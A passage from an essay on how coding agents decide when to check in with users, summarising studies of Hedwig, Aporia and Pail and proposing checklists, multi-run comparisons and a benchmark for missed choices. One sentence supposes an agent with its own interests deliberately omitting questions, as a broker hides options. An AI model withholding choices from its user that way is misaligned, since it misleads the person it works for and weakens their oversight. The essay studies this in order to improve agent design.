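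Developers seem to want this kind of selectiveness. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years' programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way over a single confirmation at the end.

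Hedwig, the coding agent that came out of the survey, uses the developer's past approvals and refusals to learn when to interrupt. A statistical rule outside the language model scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change and how much of the program it could affect. In a small test with 11 file changes and an invented cautious developer, an AI judge decided that four of the changes needed a check-in. Hedwig checked in six times, including for all four of those changes. Claude Code, with the same developer's wishes written into its instructions, checked in twice and missed two. For an invented developer who wanted few interruptions, Hedwig made four unnecessary check-ins and Claude Code made none.

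Shukla and colleagues consider Hedwig's mistakes the less serious kind, because an extra check-in takes about two seconds. A user can press a key in that time but would need longer to think through a question about blind review.

### When the agent picks the questions

An agent that applies the rule has to estimate p and C itself, and its estimates of p will tend to be worst for the choices it understands least. Suppose Nikos's agent made reviewing single-blind out of habit and puts the chance that he would object at 1%. With five hours at stake, it expects a question to save three minutes on average. Answering would take Nikos five minutes, so the agent doesn't ask. If the true chance is 40%, the question would have saved two hours on average.

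A user can't correct this estimate without knowing about the choice. An agent with interests of its own could also leave out questions deliberately, as a broker might leave out options.

Kasibatla and colleagues acknowledge that Aporia may miss the most valuable questions, and they describe finding the critical decisions as an open problem. They partly address this by letting users add their own decisions. Nikos added two, on double-blind review and administrator access. Both came from what he already knew, so this feature is least useful to users without such knowledge, who need the most help.

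### Looking for omitted choices elsewhere

A second system could read the goal and the finished work and list the choices that the first agent didn't mention. Of the tools tested so far, Pail comes closest to this. Its second agent found alternatives that every participant had missed, but both agents ran on GPT-4o, and Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues did not count the important choices that both overlooked.

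Hedwig uses a rule outside the language model to help decide whether to interrupt the user, but that rule is designed for risky actions. An organiser might care about the line that makes a site single-blind, even though it may be a small, ordinary change to one page. The model's own confidence is also one of the 13 features, so an agent that is confident for bad reasons can still make an interruption less likely.

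Another approach is to compare several solutions. Kasibatla and colleagues point to recent work that derives multiple-choice questions by formal analysis and uses a language model only to word them. A simpler version would send the same goal to several agents and ask the user about each difference between their designs. If one run in ten produces a double-blind site, five independent runs have a 41% chance of including at least one, and 20 runs have an 88% chance. But if every agent makes the same choice by default, more runs won't reveal the alternative.

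Specialists could also write checklists for common kinds of project. A checklist for conference sites would include who can see whose names, and the agent would have to state its choice on every item. Neither the agent nor the user would need to realise that an item was important. Checklists would work less well for unusual projects, and long ones would cause the same overload as Pail.

None of the studies of Aporia, Waypoint, Pail or Hedwig tested specialists' checklists or comparisons between agents, or measured how many important choices its own tool failed to show. Researchers could measure the missed choices without recruiting users. For each of 50 ordinary requests, specialists would list the choices on which real clients disagree. The researchers would then give each tool the same requests and record how many of those choices it showed and how near the top of its list they appeared.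 They should count a choice as found only if the tool names the alternative. By that standard, Aporia's question about hiding reviewers from authors would not count as showing Nikos double-blind review.
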